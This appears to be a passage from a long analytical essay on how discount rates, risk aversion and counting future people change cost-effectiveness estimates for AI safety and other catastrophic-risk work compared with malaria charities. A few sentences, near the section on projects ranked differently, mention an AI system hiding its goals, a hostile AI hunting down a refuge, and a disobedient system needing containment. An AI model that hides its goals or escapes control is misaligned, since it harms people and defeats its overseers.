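US guidance on discount rates has changed twice since 2023. From 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects how people trade present for future consumption, and the higher one reflects returns on investment. In November 2023, the Biden administration dropped the 7% rate and adopted one that began at 2% and fell to 1.1% for effects in 2164–2172, according to the National Law Review. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the budget office rescinded the new guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which makes the 7% rate in Shulman and Thornley's harshest calculation official again.

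| Guidance | Rate for early benefits | Rate for later benefits |
|---|---|---|
| UK, before the announced cut | 3.5% (1.5% for health) | 3.0% in years 31–75, then 2.5% |
| UK review, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% in years 31–75, then 2.25% to year 125 |
| UK review, social insurance projects | 1.5% | 1.0% in years 31–75, then 0.75% to year 125 |
| US, 2003 version, now in force again | 3% and 7% | – |
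| US, 2023 version, rescinded | 2.0% | Falls gradually to 1.1% |

The rates in the table fall over time because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. If growth is slow, people in the distant future will be poorer than expected, and a benefit to them will be worth more. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom would stop using standard rates and ask officials to analyse the effects on welfare explicitly, because small errors in the rate compound into enormous ones.

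### How much of the total belongs to the living

A simple model shows what a constant rate does to each estimate. Suppose that the population stays at 8 billion forever, that everyone alive today has exactly 40 years left, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone now. With continuous discounting at a yearly rate r, a life-year t years from now counts for e^(−rt) of a present one. Adding up the years gives

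all future life-years = 8 billion ÷ r

life-years of people alive today = 8 billion × (1 − e^(−40r)) ÷ r

so the living account for 1 − e^(−40r) of the total. Without discounting, the total is infinite unless humanity comes to an end, so the top row of the table stops after a million years.

| Discount rate | All future life-years | Life-years of people alive today | Share of the living | Total as a multiple of the living |
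|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, for a million years | 8,000 trillion | 320 billion | 0.004% | 25,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 trillion | 290 billion | 18% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 800 billion | 264 billion | 33% | 3.0 |
| 3% | 267 billion | 186 billion | 70% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 160 billion | 138 billion | 86% | 1.2 |

A 3% discount rate makes the long-term estimate 30,000 times smaller but reduces the near-term estimate by only 42%, which removes most of the gap between them. At that rate, including future people raises the value of preventing the catastrophe by less than half, so someone who accepts the rate for lives hardly needs to decide whether future people count.

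With discounting, the totals are no longer astronomical, even for larger future populations. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a present one. Even 10³⁴ digital minds living at that time, the number per century in the largest of Newberry's scenarios, would together count for far less than one living person.

Raising the discount rate from zero to 0.5% reduces the multiple much more than raising it from 3% to 5%. The UK's 0.5% allowance for pure time preference cuts the multiple from 25,000 to 5.5 on its own. If Ord's risk of one in six per century continued forever, it would cut the multiple to about 14 without any pure time preference.

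The shares depend somewhat on the assumption that everyone alive today has exactly 40 years left. If they instead died off steadily over 80 years, which gives the same average, they would account for 31% of the total at a 1% discount rate, 62% at 3% and 75% at 5%.

The timing of the catastrophe makes a larger difference. If it came in 20 years, people alive today would lose 160 billion life-years, or 66 billion discounted at 3%. That is only 45% of the discounted total of 146 billion, which includes people not yet born. People born fairly soon, including children born before the catastrophe, would lose most of the rest.

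Discounting also shrinks the advantage that counting life-years gives to global health charities. At 3%, a small child's 58 remaining years become 27 and an average person's 32.5 become 21, so the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. The child loses proportionally more because the extra years are the most distant. This makes AI safety compare better with the charities if the catastrophe is close. If it is 20 years away, the same rate almost halves the value of preventing it, while the deaths a charity prevents this year are not discounted for delay.

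### A published case

Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted their estimates for biological risk to reflect the views of policymakers who care mainly about the near future. Their three estimates of extinction risk came from a survey at a 2008 conference, the dangers of research on pandemic pathogens, and an extrapolation from the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks. The table gives the cost per life-year of their $250 billion health programme.

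| Source of the risk estimate | No discounting | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13–5 | $770–30,000 | $1,300–52,000 |
| Pathogen research | $31–1,600 | $190,000–9.7 million | $330,000–16 million |
| Past wars and attacks | $18–50 | $110,000–310,000 | $190,000–500,000 |

They report that discounting reduces the benefits by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The cost per life-year rises by a factor of about 6,000 at a 1% discount rate and 10,000 at 5%. It rises less than the benefits fall because they also discounted costs that would come later in the century.

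Without discounting, the programme is cheap under all three risk estimates compared with the $100,000 per QALY that rich countries often accept. With discounting, it is cheap by that standard only under the survey's estimate, which is by far the highest of the three.

The 1% and 5% columns are suspiciously close, because moving from 1% to 5% should cut the value of an endless future to a fifth. A calculation reproduces the survey row to within about 5% if it spreads the costs over the century but treats every prevented extinction as if it would have happened immediately. Discounting the benefits for the same delay as the costs would give $1,250–50,000 at 1% and $6,250–250,000 at 5%. At 5%, the programme would then fail the $100,000 test if the risk is near the bottom of the survey's range.

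The bottom of that corrected range, $6,250, is close to an undiscounted near-term estimate. With Lewis's figure of 247 billion life-years for people alive today, the same programme would cost about $5,100 per life-year at the survey's higher risk. But a discount rate is only a rough substitute for counting just the living. A 5% rate gives a 20-year-old's life at age 50 less than a quarter of its present weight, even though that person is already alive. It also gives almost full weight to a child born next year, whom a strict person-affecting view would not count at all.

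### Is later welfare worth less?

The bomb with a thousand-year timer is also a problem for pure time preference. Suppose it will kill 8 billion people. At a discount rate of 1% a year, their deaths count for as much as about 363,000 deaths today, and at 5% they count for much less than one death today. Yet the victims will suffer just as much, and distance in time seems no better a reason to discount their deaths than distance in space.

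Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that most of the detailed philosophical work rejects giving future generations less inherent value. They cite Parfit, the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher John Broome for this view, and the philosopher James Lenman against it. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, sided with the majority. In a passage that *Optimal bioenergy power generation for climate change mitigation* quotes, it gave a future generation, if it will exist, "the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one".

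Some critics of Stern replied that pure time preference fits how people behave in markets. People do often choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, but this mostly shows how they treat their own future. Neglecting their own old age doesn't give them the right to neglect someone else's. Other critics pointed out that distant effects are hard to forecast. This difficulty belongs in the probabilities, as in Tarsney's models, where an estimator can adjust it for each project.

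A more practical defence of discounting is that treating all generations equally could demand almost unlimited sacrifice from people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments could never accept. Someone who shares their worry could instead limit each generation's sacrifice, without claiming that later people matter less.

The most sympathetic defence of discounting is based on partiality. Most people think that parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and many think that a government may favour its own citizens. In the same way, we might be allowed to favour our own generation and the next two or three, whom we will know and love, over people in the distant future.

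But partiality doesn't support a constant discount rate. We may care less about our grandchildren's grandchildren than about our grandchildren, but someone born in 3,000 years is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 2,000 years. At 1% a year, the later person would count for about 22,000 times less. Partiality is also a better reason for helping one's own family first than for harming strangers, so it does little to excuse the bomb.

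A fixed lower weight for all future people would represent partiality better than discounting does, and it would leave the later years of people alive today at full value. But the weight would have to be extremely low to have the same effect. In the million-year example, if each life-year of a future person counts a thousandth as much as a living person's, the total is still 26 times the living people's share. To reduce that multiple to 1.4, as a 3% discount rate does, the weight would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

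Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on the public's own time preference. They kept the UK's rate of 0.5%, relying partly on expert opinion. But for projects that affect several generations, they want the undiscounted benefits published year by year, so that people can argue about fairness separately.

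## How should uncertainty and very small probabilities be handled?

The calculations so far treat a tiny chance of saving billions of people as equal to saving a much smaller number for certain. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, for example, give a cost of $12,500 per living person saved. At that cost, a $1 million grant for AI safety saves 80 people in expectation, but only through a 1-in-100-million chance of saving 8 billion. Suppose a malaria charity would save about 200 people with the same money, at $5,000 each. The true number could be 100 or 400 if the charity has misjudged its effect, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

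With these figures, the choice is easy for most donors, because the charity saves more people on average and is also far more likely to save someone. Now suppose AI safety work is ten times more cost-effective, at $1,250 per life. The grant then saves 800 people in expectation, four times as many as the charity, but has only a 1-in-10-million chance of saving anyone, so the choice now depends on the donor's attitude to uncertainty.

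### Ways of weighing the gamble

A donor who maximises expected value gives the $1 million to AI safety, because 800 expected lives saved is more than 200. The grant lowers the risk of death for each of 8 billion people by 1 in 10 million, and a cut in someone's risk is worth as much to them whether or not everyone else shares it. However, the donor can't rely on results averaging out over many grants, because the grants all depend on the same event. Even after 1,000 such grants, there would be a 99.99% chance that they had made no difference.

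Many people would rather save 200 people for certain than fund the AI grant. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) traces this preference to aversion to risk in the difference one makes oneself. Someone who is instead averse to risk in how well the world goes especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Extinction is the worst outcome in the example, so that person may favour the AI grant even more strongly than someone who just counts expected lives.

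Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with benevolence. In a version of one of their examples, ten people will survive a disaster if a coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails. Option A saves ten more people either way, so 20 or 10 survive. Option B saves nobody on heads and 22 people on tails, so 10 or 22 survive. Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should prefer B, because both options give a 50% chance of 10 survivors, but the other outcome is 22 survivors under B and only 20 under A. But a donor who is averse enough to making no difference will choose A, because A always saves somebody.

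The same attitude can also defeat a group's purpose. Suppose two donors can each either save two people for certain, with slight harm, or fund a risky project that saves four people or nobody. The two risky projects depend on opposite conditions, so exactly one of them will work. The donors save four people in total whether both play safe or both take the risk, but they do harm only if they play safe. Funders who back rival approaches to AI safety are in a similar position, except that all of their approaches might fail.

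These examples show that the wish to make a difference is partly about the donor's own role. That wish is also hard to apply consistently. A $100 gift to the malaria charity has only about a 2% chance of preventing a death, yet few people see that as a reason not to give. But the examples don't prove that the donor with $1 million should choose AI safety. The grant makes humanity's survival slightly more likely, and the charity makes the world slightly better if humanity survives, so neither option is better in the way that B is better than A.

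We also don't know whether the chance is really 1 in 10 million. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to treating two cases alike because they have the same estimated probability when the reasoning behind one is much weaker. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 1 in 5 million. The grant then saves either 8 or 1,600 people in expectation, with an average of about 800. A donor who is averse to unknown probabilities might put 90% of the weight on the lower figure, which reduces the average to 167 and makes the charity the better choice. But it is hard to justify a weight of 90% rather than 60%, and 60% would leave AI safety well ahead.

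Donors can also split their money. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that avoiding risk and avoiding unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to do so. Half the money would save 100 people from malaria, and the other half would buy a 1-in-20-million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

A donor who has no objection to gambling may still doubt the estimate. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, defends a preference for strong evidence over a high apparent expected value. The usual method is to start with what similar projects achieve and move towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability warrants:

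adjusted estimate = starting point + w × (new estimate − starting point)

w = variance of the starting point ÷ (variance of the starting point + variance of the error)

This holds if both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose that $1 million usually saves about 100 people, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the estimate of 800 has a standard error of 300. Then w is 10,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1, and the adjusted estimate is 170 people, fewer than the charity saves. If someone instead claimed 8,000 people with a standard error of 3,000, the adjusted estimate would be only 109, because the much larger error gives the claim far less weight.

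The weakness of this adjustment is that it depends on the starting distribution. A bell curve centred on 100 lives saved, with a standard deviation of 100, makes a project that saves 1,000 people practically impossible, so even good evidence for one would look like a mistake. Someone who thinks a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest should start with a distribution that allows for them, and will then reduce large estimates by less.

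The simplest approach is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, shows that the result then depends on how one divides up the action. He estimates that crossing a British road once without looking adds about 8 in a million to the risk of serious injury. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore that risk every time, but crossing once a day for 80 years would give them about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. Similarly, one AI safety grant with a 1-in-10-million effect falls below a threshold of one in a million, even though a programme of 1,000 such grants is far above it.

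### What Rethink Priorities found

Rethink Priorities' 2023 analysis, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, compares causes under several of these attitudes. It includes two kinds of project to reduce existential risk. The riskier kind has a larger expected effect but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Each score in the table is a power of ten, so a 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

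| Project and how long its effect lasts | Neutral about risk | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unknown probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier, 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer, 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Riskier, 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Safer, 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

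For a donor who is even slightly averse to making no difference, the riskier projects are worse than doing nothing. The safer ones are still better than doing nothing at a low level of this aversion, but not at the moderate level in the table. A risk-neutral donor would gamble on saving 1,000 people, instead of saving 10 for certain, if the chance of success was above 1%. According to Rethink Priorities, a donor who would take that gamble only if the chance was at least 3% should not fund any of the projects. Aversion to unknown probabilities, at the level shown, counts heavily against projects that might backfire but leaves the safer ones far ahead of malaria nets.

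None of these scores is a near-term estimate, because even the shorter period includes centuries of people not yet born. The average living person has about 32.5 years left, so counting only the living would cut the benefits in the 100–1,000-year rows to roughly a tenth. For a risk-neutral donor, the safer project would then score about the same as the Against Malaria Foundation.

### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

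In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the promised reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes the expected value of paying him positive. Critics say the case for AI safety works the same way, by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff.

Most people who work on AI safety, however, don't think the probability of the catastrophe is tiny. They typically put it at 1% or 10%, and the 1 in 10 million is the effect of one grant. Voting is similar. Lewis cites work that put the chance of casting the deciding vote at between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, which is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million in an election with 10 million voters. One person's vaccination is also unlikely to be the one that stops an epidemic, though a vaccination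 campaign may well stop it. Airline pilots rehearse for engine failures that lead to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and people don't regard this as a case of Pascal's mugging.

Lewis suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging shouldn't arise if at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions gives a risk of one in a million or more. The original grant has only a 1 in 100 million chance by itself, but it passes this test as part of a larger effort. Spending $1.85 billion a year for ten years at the same cost-effectiveness would lower the risk by about 1 in 5,400.

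The comparison with voting is limited, though, because we know that votes together decide an election, but we don't know that safety grants together make a catastrophe less likely. If the whole field achieves nothing, each donor also achieves nothing. Lewis's reply therefore answers the objection that one donor's chance of making a difference is too small to matter, but not the objection that the estimate of that chance is a guess.

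*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but tend to get confused at around 1 in a billion. This suggests estimating the effect of a large programme first and then dividing it among the grants, as Greaves and MacAskill do when they start from $1 billion. Intuition is little help in judging directly whether one grant's chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion.

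### Why the objection is stronger against long-term estimates

A near-term estimate can't rely on arbitrarily small probabilities, because it counts at most 8 billion people. To save more than 200 of them in expectation, a $1 million grant needs a greater than 1-in-40-million chance of preventing extinction. If the real chance is a thousand times smaller, the grant saves less than one person in expectation, far fewer than the malaria charity would.

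If enough future lives are at stake, a donation with almost any chance of preventing extinction, however small, can match one that saves people today. In an example from their 2022 paper, Greaves and colleagues suppose that a $1,000 donation has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's earlier figures imply a chance of 1 in 100 billion for the same sum, which is ten trillion times as high. At the smaller probability, the donation would be expected to save almost none of the people alive today, but it would still match the malaria charity if 2 × 10²³ future lives were at stake. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the number of future lives is higher than that.

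The size of the future can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. An essay by Arel estimates that work on existential risk saves one future life per $100 on pessimistic assumptions, 10³⁶ per dollar on moderate ones and 10⁷² per dollar on optimistic ones. The moderate and optimistic estimates assume the same amount of work and the same ten-point reduction in risk. They differ by a factor of 10³⁶ only because the optimistic one allows a small chance that computers will approach the limits of physics and run far more digital minds. Multiplying the optimistic estimate by a further 1-in-10³⁰ chance of being right would still leave it a million times larger than the moderate one.

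Rethink Priorities has built a newer model to advise donors and run its fund. *How the Donor Compass model works* uses the example of a donor who gives a weight of one tenth to effects more than 500 years away. A fund for AI safety scores 1.10 × 10³⁰ and GiveWell scores 20,024. The example then reduces the weight of the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes, down to zero for the top 0.1%. GiveWell's score falls only to 19,796, but the AI fund's falls to −2.71 × 10³¹, because the remaining outcomes contain more harm than benefit.

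The AI fund's original score was therefore a small difference between two much larger numbers, and changing either by about 4% could reverse the score's sign. The test is harsh because it trims the best outcomes and keeps the worst. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the 2.5% as a judgment call and says a different threshold would have given different results.

Another problem is that the result depends on how the donor combines the two views. Suppose the donor gives 80% credence to the sceptical view and 20% to the neutral one. If each view controls its share of a $10 million budget, GiveWell gets $8 million and a biosecurity fund gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, the biosecurity fund gets everything, because its neutral score of 1.12 × 10³¹ far outweighs the others. The AI fund would need about 96% credence in the neutral view to score above zero. Rethink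 Priorities' own fund uses 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, and its staff say this keeps huge long-term numbers from determining every decision. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund allocated more than $700,000 in its first round.

### Wide ranges and optimistic tails

Near-term estimates escape these astronomical numbers, but their averages can still depend on a few optimistic possibilities. Suppose a donor's best guess is that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 10%. The donor also guesses that $1 billion would remove 0.1% of that risk, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. Multiplying the best guesses gives 80 lives per $1 million. If the two inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the full result is much more spread out:

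1. The 90% range runs from 3 to about 2,100 lives.
2. The median is 80 lives, well below the malaria charity's 200.
3. The mean is about 570 lives, well above it.
4. The most optimistic 5% of possibilities supply about 63% of that mean.

The mean is the right figure for someone who wants to save as many people as possible in expectation, provided they average the lives saved and not the cost per life. But it depends heavily on the ends of the ranges, which people usually choose with little thought. If the donor became less sure about the effect of $1 billion and widened that range to 0.005–2%, the median would stay at 80, but the mean would roughly double to 1,100. The grant would look better because the donor was less sure of its effect, which is a good reason to compare the result with what similar projects have achieved. Jones's simulations similarly depended on the ranges he chose.

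The mean also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. People who think AI is very dangerous may also think the danger is hard to reduce. If the logarithms of the two inputs had a correlation of −0.5, the mean would fall from 570 to about 210, almost equal to the charity's figure. Rethink Priorities treated most inputs as independent in its 2023 model and warned that correlations it had left out could reverse its comparisons.

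Simulations can also give unreliable averages when very rare events matter. Rethink Priorities found that when its model allowed for a long future, the average effect of a project kept switching between positive and negative even with 150,000 simulations, and stabilized only after billions. An event with a 1-in-10-million chance would turn up in only about one out of every 67 batches of 150,000. Readers should ask whether running such a simulation again gives the same average.

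### The bias from picking the winner

Donors who choose the project with the highest estimate also tend to overestimate how many people it will save, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten AI safety projects would each save exactly 100 people with $1 million, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate for each one with a standard error of 100. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 254 on average. A donor who picks that project expects to save more people than the malaria charity's 200 but actually saves 100.

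The optimizer's curse also affects malaria charities, since GiveWell chose them from many candidates, but it is smaller where the errors are smaller. With a standard error of 10, the best of the ten estimates would average only 115. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours the options we know least about. Donors who don't use numerical estimates have the same problem, because informal judgement also involves searching for the best option under uncertainty, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes.

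A donor can reduce the bias by adjusting every estimate towards a common starting point before comparing them, as long as the donor has a fair idea of how large the errors are. A second estimate by someone who had no part in the choice also helps, because it is unlikely to repeat the lucky error that put a project first.

### Reporting a range and a break-even value

A single cost per life conceals all of this. A more useful report gives the range, the mean and the break-even value, which is the result at which the donor should be indifferent between the two options:

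break-even reduction in risk = lives the alternative would save ÷ people the catastrophe would kill

For a $1 million grant this is 200 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.025 microdooms. At the same rate, $1 billion would have to remove 25 microdooms, which is 0.25% of a 1% risk. The report on the grant in the lognormal example would look like this:

| What to report | $1 million for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Median | 80 lives |
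| 90% range | 3 to 2,100 lives |
| Mean | 570 lives |
| Break-even value | 200 lives, if $1 billion removes 0.25% of a 1% risk |
| Probability that the true expected number is above break-even | 32% |
| Chance that this grant prevents the catastrophe | About 1 in 14 million |

Readers who disagree with the inputs can substitute their own. If they put the risk at 0.1%, for example, $1 billion has to remove 2.5% of that risk to break even with the charity. Some donors may also discount the grant because they dislike the gamble or distrust the optimistic tail. The mean estimate of lives saved by the grant is 2.8 times what the charity would save, so the charity is the better choice for donors who discount the grant by more than about 65%.

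## When do near-term and long-term estimates recommend different actions?

Counting future people makes the value of AI safety work much larger but often leaves the ranking of projects unchanged. If two projects only lower the risk of extinction, over the same period, both kinds of estimate favour whichever lowers it more. The ranking can change if one of them does something else, such as handing out mosquito nets, preventing a nuclear war or helping a few people survive one.

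### Would a near-term policy be enough?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can mostly ignore these differences. They compare two government policies. The first funds every measure against catastrophe that is worth its cost to living citizens. The second, a "strong longtermist policy", starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They claim that the first would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the second. Both policies would fund the best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, because these are also good ways to save living people. Shulman and Thornley expect additional spending beyond those measures to achieve much less.

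Near-term and long-term estimates can recommend different actions when measures overlap, because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, either of two pandemic measures would halve a 1% risk on its own. If both are used, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second halves what remains, removing only 0.25. At $646 billion per 0.1 points, the figure from their harsh cost-benefit calculation, the first is worth $3.2 trillion to Americans and the second $1.6 trillion. If each costs $2 trillion, a government would fund only one under a near-term policy but both under a longtermist one.

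In that case the near-term policy removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and the longtermist policy removes 0.75, a large gap. The gap is small only if the near-term policy has already funded many measures. If four measures had each halved the remaining risk, about 0.06% would be left, and a fifth would remove only 0.03 points. The claim therefore depends on how many good measures are cheap, and Shulman and Thornley don't quantify "almost".

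A rough calculation for AI is less favourable to them. Suppose that funders spend $18.5 billion over the decade and that each doubling removes 3% of Ord's 1.05% risk for the decade. On the same harsh assumptions, each doubling is worth about $203 billion to Americans:

1. The first four doublings cost $18.5 billion, $37 billion, $74 billion and $148 billion, so all of them pass the near-term test.
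2. The fifth costs $296 billion, so it fails. The near-term policy stops after removing 12% of the risk.
3. A longtermist government might pay for three more doublings. That would bring total spending to about $2.4 trillion and remove 21% of the risk.

The near-term policy achieves little more than half as much. With Shulman and Thornley's more favorable assumptions, a fifth doubling also passes, and the near-term policy removes 15%. The two policies would achieve almost the same amount only if returns diminished faster than on this logarithmic curve, which might happen if the remaining ideas are poor. But some measures also strengthen each other. For example, testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and having the power to stop their release each achieve little without the other.

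The gap is also wider outside the US. In a forum discussion of the chapter, Ord said that the UK has about a fifth as many people and values each life at about a fifth as much, so the same package is worth about 1/25 as much there. Even the $8.05 trillion of benefits in the more favorable US calculation would shrink to about $320 billion, less than the package's $400 billion cost. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. Ord agreed that this would help, but said that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain.

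### How much can a government ask of the living?

Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would keep a longtermist policy, even if it would reduce the risk by more, because of the sacrifices it would require. For example, a government could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for such projects, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it from office.

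Ord replied that caring about future people doesn't commit anyone to this. Many people believe everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, without concluding that a government should impoverish its own citizens to help foreigners. Someone can likewise think people matter equally whenever they live, and still limit what the state may demand of people alive today. He also thought Shulman and Thornley were attacking a straw man, because he knew of no one who seriously advocated ignoring what voters will accept.

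Ord's own proposals were modest. He estimated that the world spent less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risks. He suggested raising that at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term. A hundredfold increase would bring spending to less than 0.1% of world income, while Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year. Ord's long-term target is about eight times that percentage, which is a real disagreement, but even his target would require only a limited sacrifice.

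Thornley conceded that some arguments for protecting future people avoid extreme conclusions, but he objected that a finance ministry can't use them to decide when to stop spending. Officials can use cost-benefit analysis to calculate how much $1 billion must reduce the risk to be worth spending, which they can't do with a rule like "limit the sacrifice". That is a good reason for them to use the near-term test, though it doesn't show that the test sets the right limit. Ord also observed that politicians can persuade voters to accept more than they first wanted to, and gave the example of ending slavery.

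### Projects that the estimates rank differently

The table compares five invented projects that cost $1 billion each. It assumes 10¹⁴ future people, and the first row uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI.

| What $1 billion buys | Living people saved | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.001-point cut in the risk of extinction from AI | 80,000 | 1 billion |
| A refuge for 10,000 people | 1 | 1 billion |
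| A 0.005-point cut in the risk of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion | 250,000 | 100 million |
| A 0.2-point cut in the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 100 million | 200,000 | None, if humanity recovers |
| A 0.01-point cut in the risk that AI entrenches bad values | 0 | Equivalent of 1 billion |

**Refuges** are shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. The refuge in the table has a 0.1% chance of facing a pandemic that kills everyone outside. If that happens, it has a 10% chance of keeping the pathogen out, and its occupants then have a 10% chance of rebuilding civilisation. In expectation, the refuge saves only one living person for $1 billion, but it saves as many future lives as the AI project. A reader of *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a 2022 forum essay, noted that this focus on "the last person" matters more for pandemics than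 for AI. A hostile AI system might search for a hidden refuge, which a pathogen can't do.

**Nuclear war** is much more likely to kill billions than to end humanity's prospects. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so about one such war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. The nuclear project in the table therefore saves three times as many living people as the AI project but a tenth as many future lives. The latter figure understates the project's long-term value if a war that humanity survives would leave humanity more exposed to other dangers or damage the societies that shape the future. Shulman and Thornley mention both possibilities but still expect a longtermist government with a fixed budget to move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

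Misuse of AI could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival. Suppose a company must choose between stopping its models from helping people make pathogens and studying how a future system might hide its goals. Preventing misuse may save more living people, especially if it works sooner, while the research may matter more to future generations. These priorities conflict less if the same pathogen could also cause extinction, or if controls built to stop criminals also help contain a disobedient system.

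**Entrenched values** may cause no deaths. In a reply to the forum essay, MacAskill said he worried that people would succeed in making AI do what they want and then use it to make poor values permanent. He thought this could eliminate a large share of the future's expected value. The last row of the table assumes that this would make each future life a tenth worse, but that people alive today wouldn't notice a difference because they already hold those values.

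A dictatorship is different because living people would suffer under it too. If it also made their lives a tenth worse, the same 0.01-point cut would be worth the equivalent of saving 80,000 living people, as much as the AI project in the first row. A near-term estimate leaves this out only if it counts only deaths. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* includes avoiding repressive governments among the ways to improve the long-term future even if humanity is going to survive.

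How long protection needs to last can also depend on which estimate is used. Someone who counts only people alive today has little reason to care whether the risk rises again in 2150. On the total view, the risk in later centuries matters a great deal, so work on lasting institutions becomes more attractive. Delaying advanced AI raises a similar conflict, since some people alive today could die waiting for any cures it would bring.

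Counting future people can also favour taking risks. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* suggests that someone who gives great weight to future generations might want to pursue gene editing despite its risks, because it could produce people with greater abilities, while someone who puts the living first might restrict the research. Shulman and Thornley instead expect longtermists to be the more cautious ones. Which view is right about a given technology depends on whether its potential harm is permanent. A long future makes a lasting benefit worth some temporary danger, but it also makes even a small risk of extinction very serious.

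### Paying for moral aims

A near-term policy could still fund some refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them. People often care about things that don't benefit them, such as wild places they will never visit. Shulman and Thornley want governments' cost-benefit analysis to include what people would give up for such causes, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. They rely on work by the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when a policy violates their moral commitments.

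American law offers some precedents. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible, and noted that pennies each would justify the cost. A court struck down a government measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on the mere existence of wilderness.

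If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the total would be

330 million × $5 = $1.65 billion a year

which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. It is also close to the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to spend in 2026. But it is small beside what Americans would pay for their own safety. On the harsh assumptions, a 0.1-point cut in the decade's risk is worth about $196 a year to each of them.

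The $5 is an illustration, and nobody has shown that Americans would pay it. People may name a generous sum in a survey because they don't have to pay it, and they might name a similar sum for each of a hundred other causes. There is better evidence that opinions about extinction can change, although a change of opinion doesn't show that people would accept a tax. In one study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

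Someone may be willing to give $5 to a moral cause only if everyone else does too, and a government can arrange that. This is a reply to the objection that charities should pay for moral causes. Counting altruism can also distort the sums, because people who care about others' benefits also care about what those others have to pay. That objection doesn't apply here, since future generations won't be paying for refuges built now.

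Shulman and Thornley go further, arguing that longtermists should commit to this standard in politics, both publicly and privately. Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, but shouldn't push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to. Otherwise the public might reasonably fear that longtermists would use any power they gained to impose heavy costs on the living, and might therefore exclude them from decisions on which both sides could have agreed.

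### Which argument to make in public

Effective altruists disagree about whether to mention future people when they explain AI risk to others. In the forum essay, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) thought that philosophers should give their real reasons but that everyone else should start with the danger to the living. If AI might kill them and everyone they know within a few decades, people don't need a theory about the distant future to want to prevent it.

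Alexander also thought that the two views rarely lead to different actions. To create a case where they would, he imagined a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. He doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

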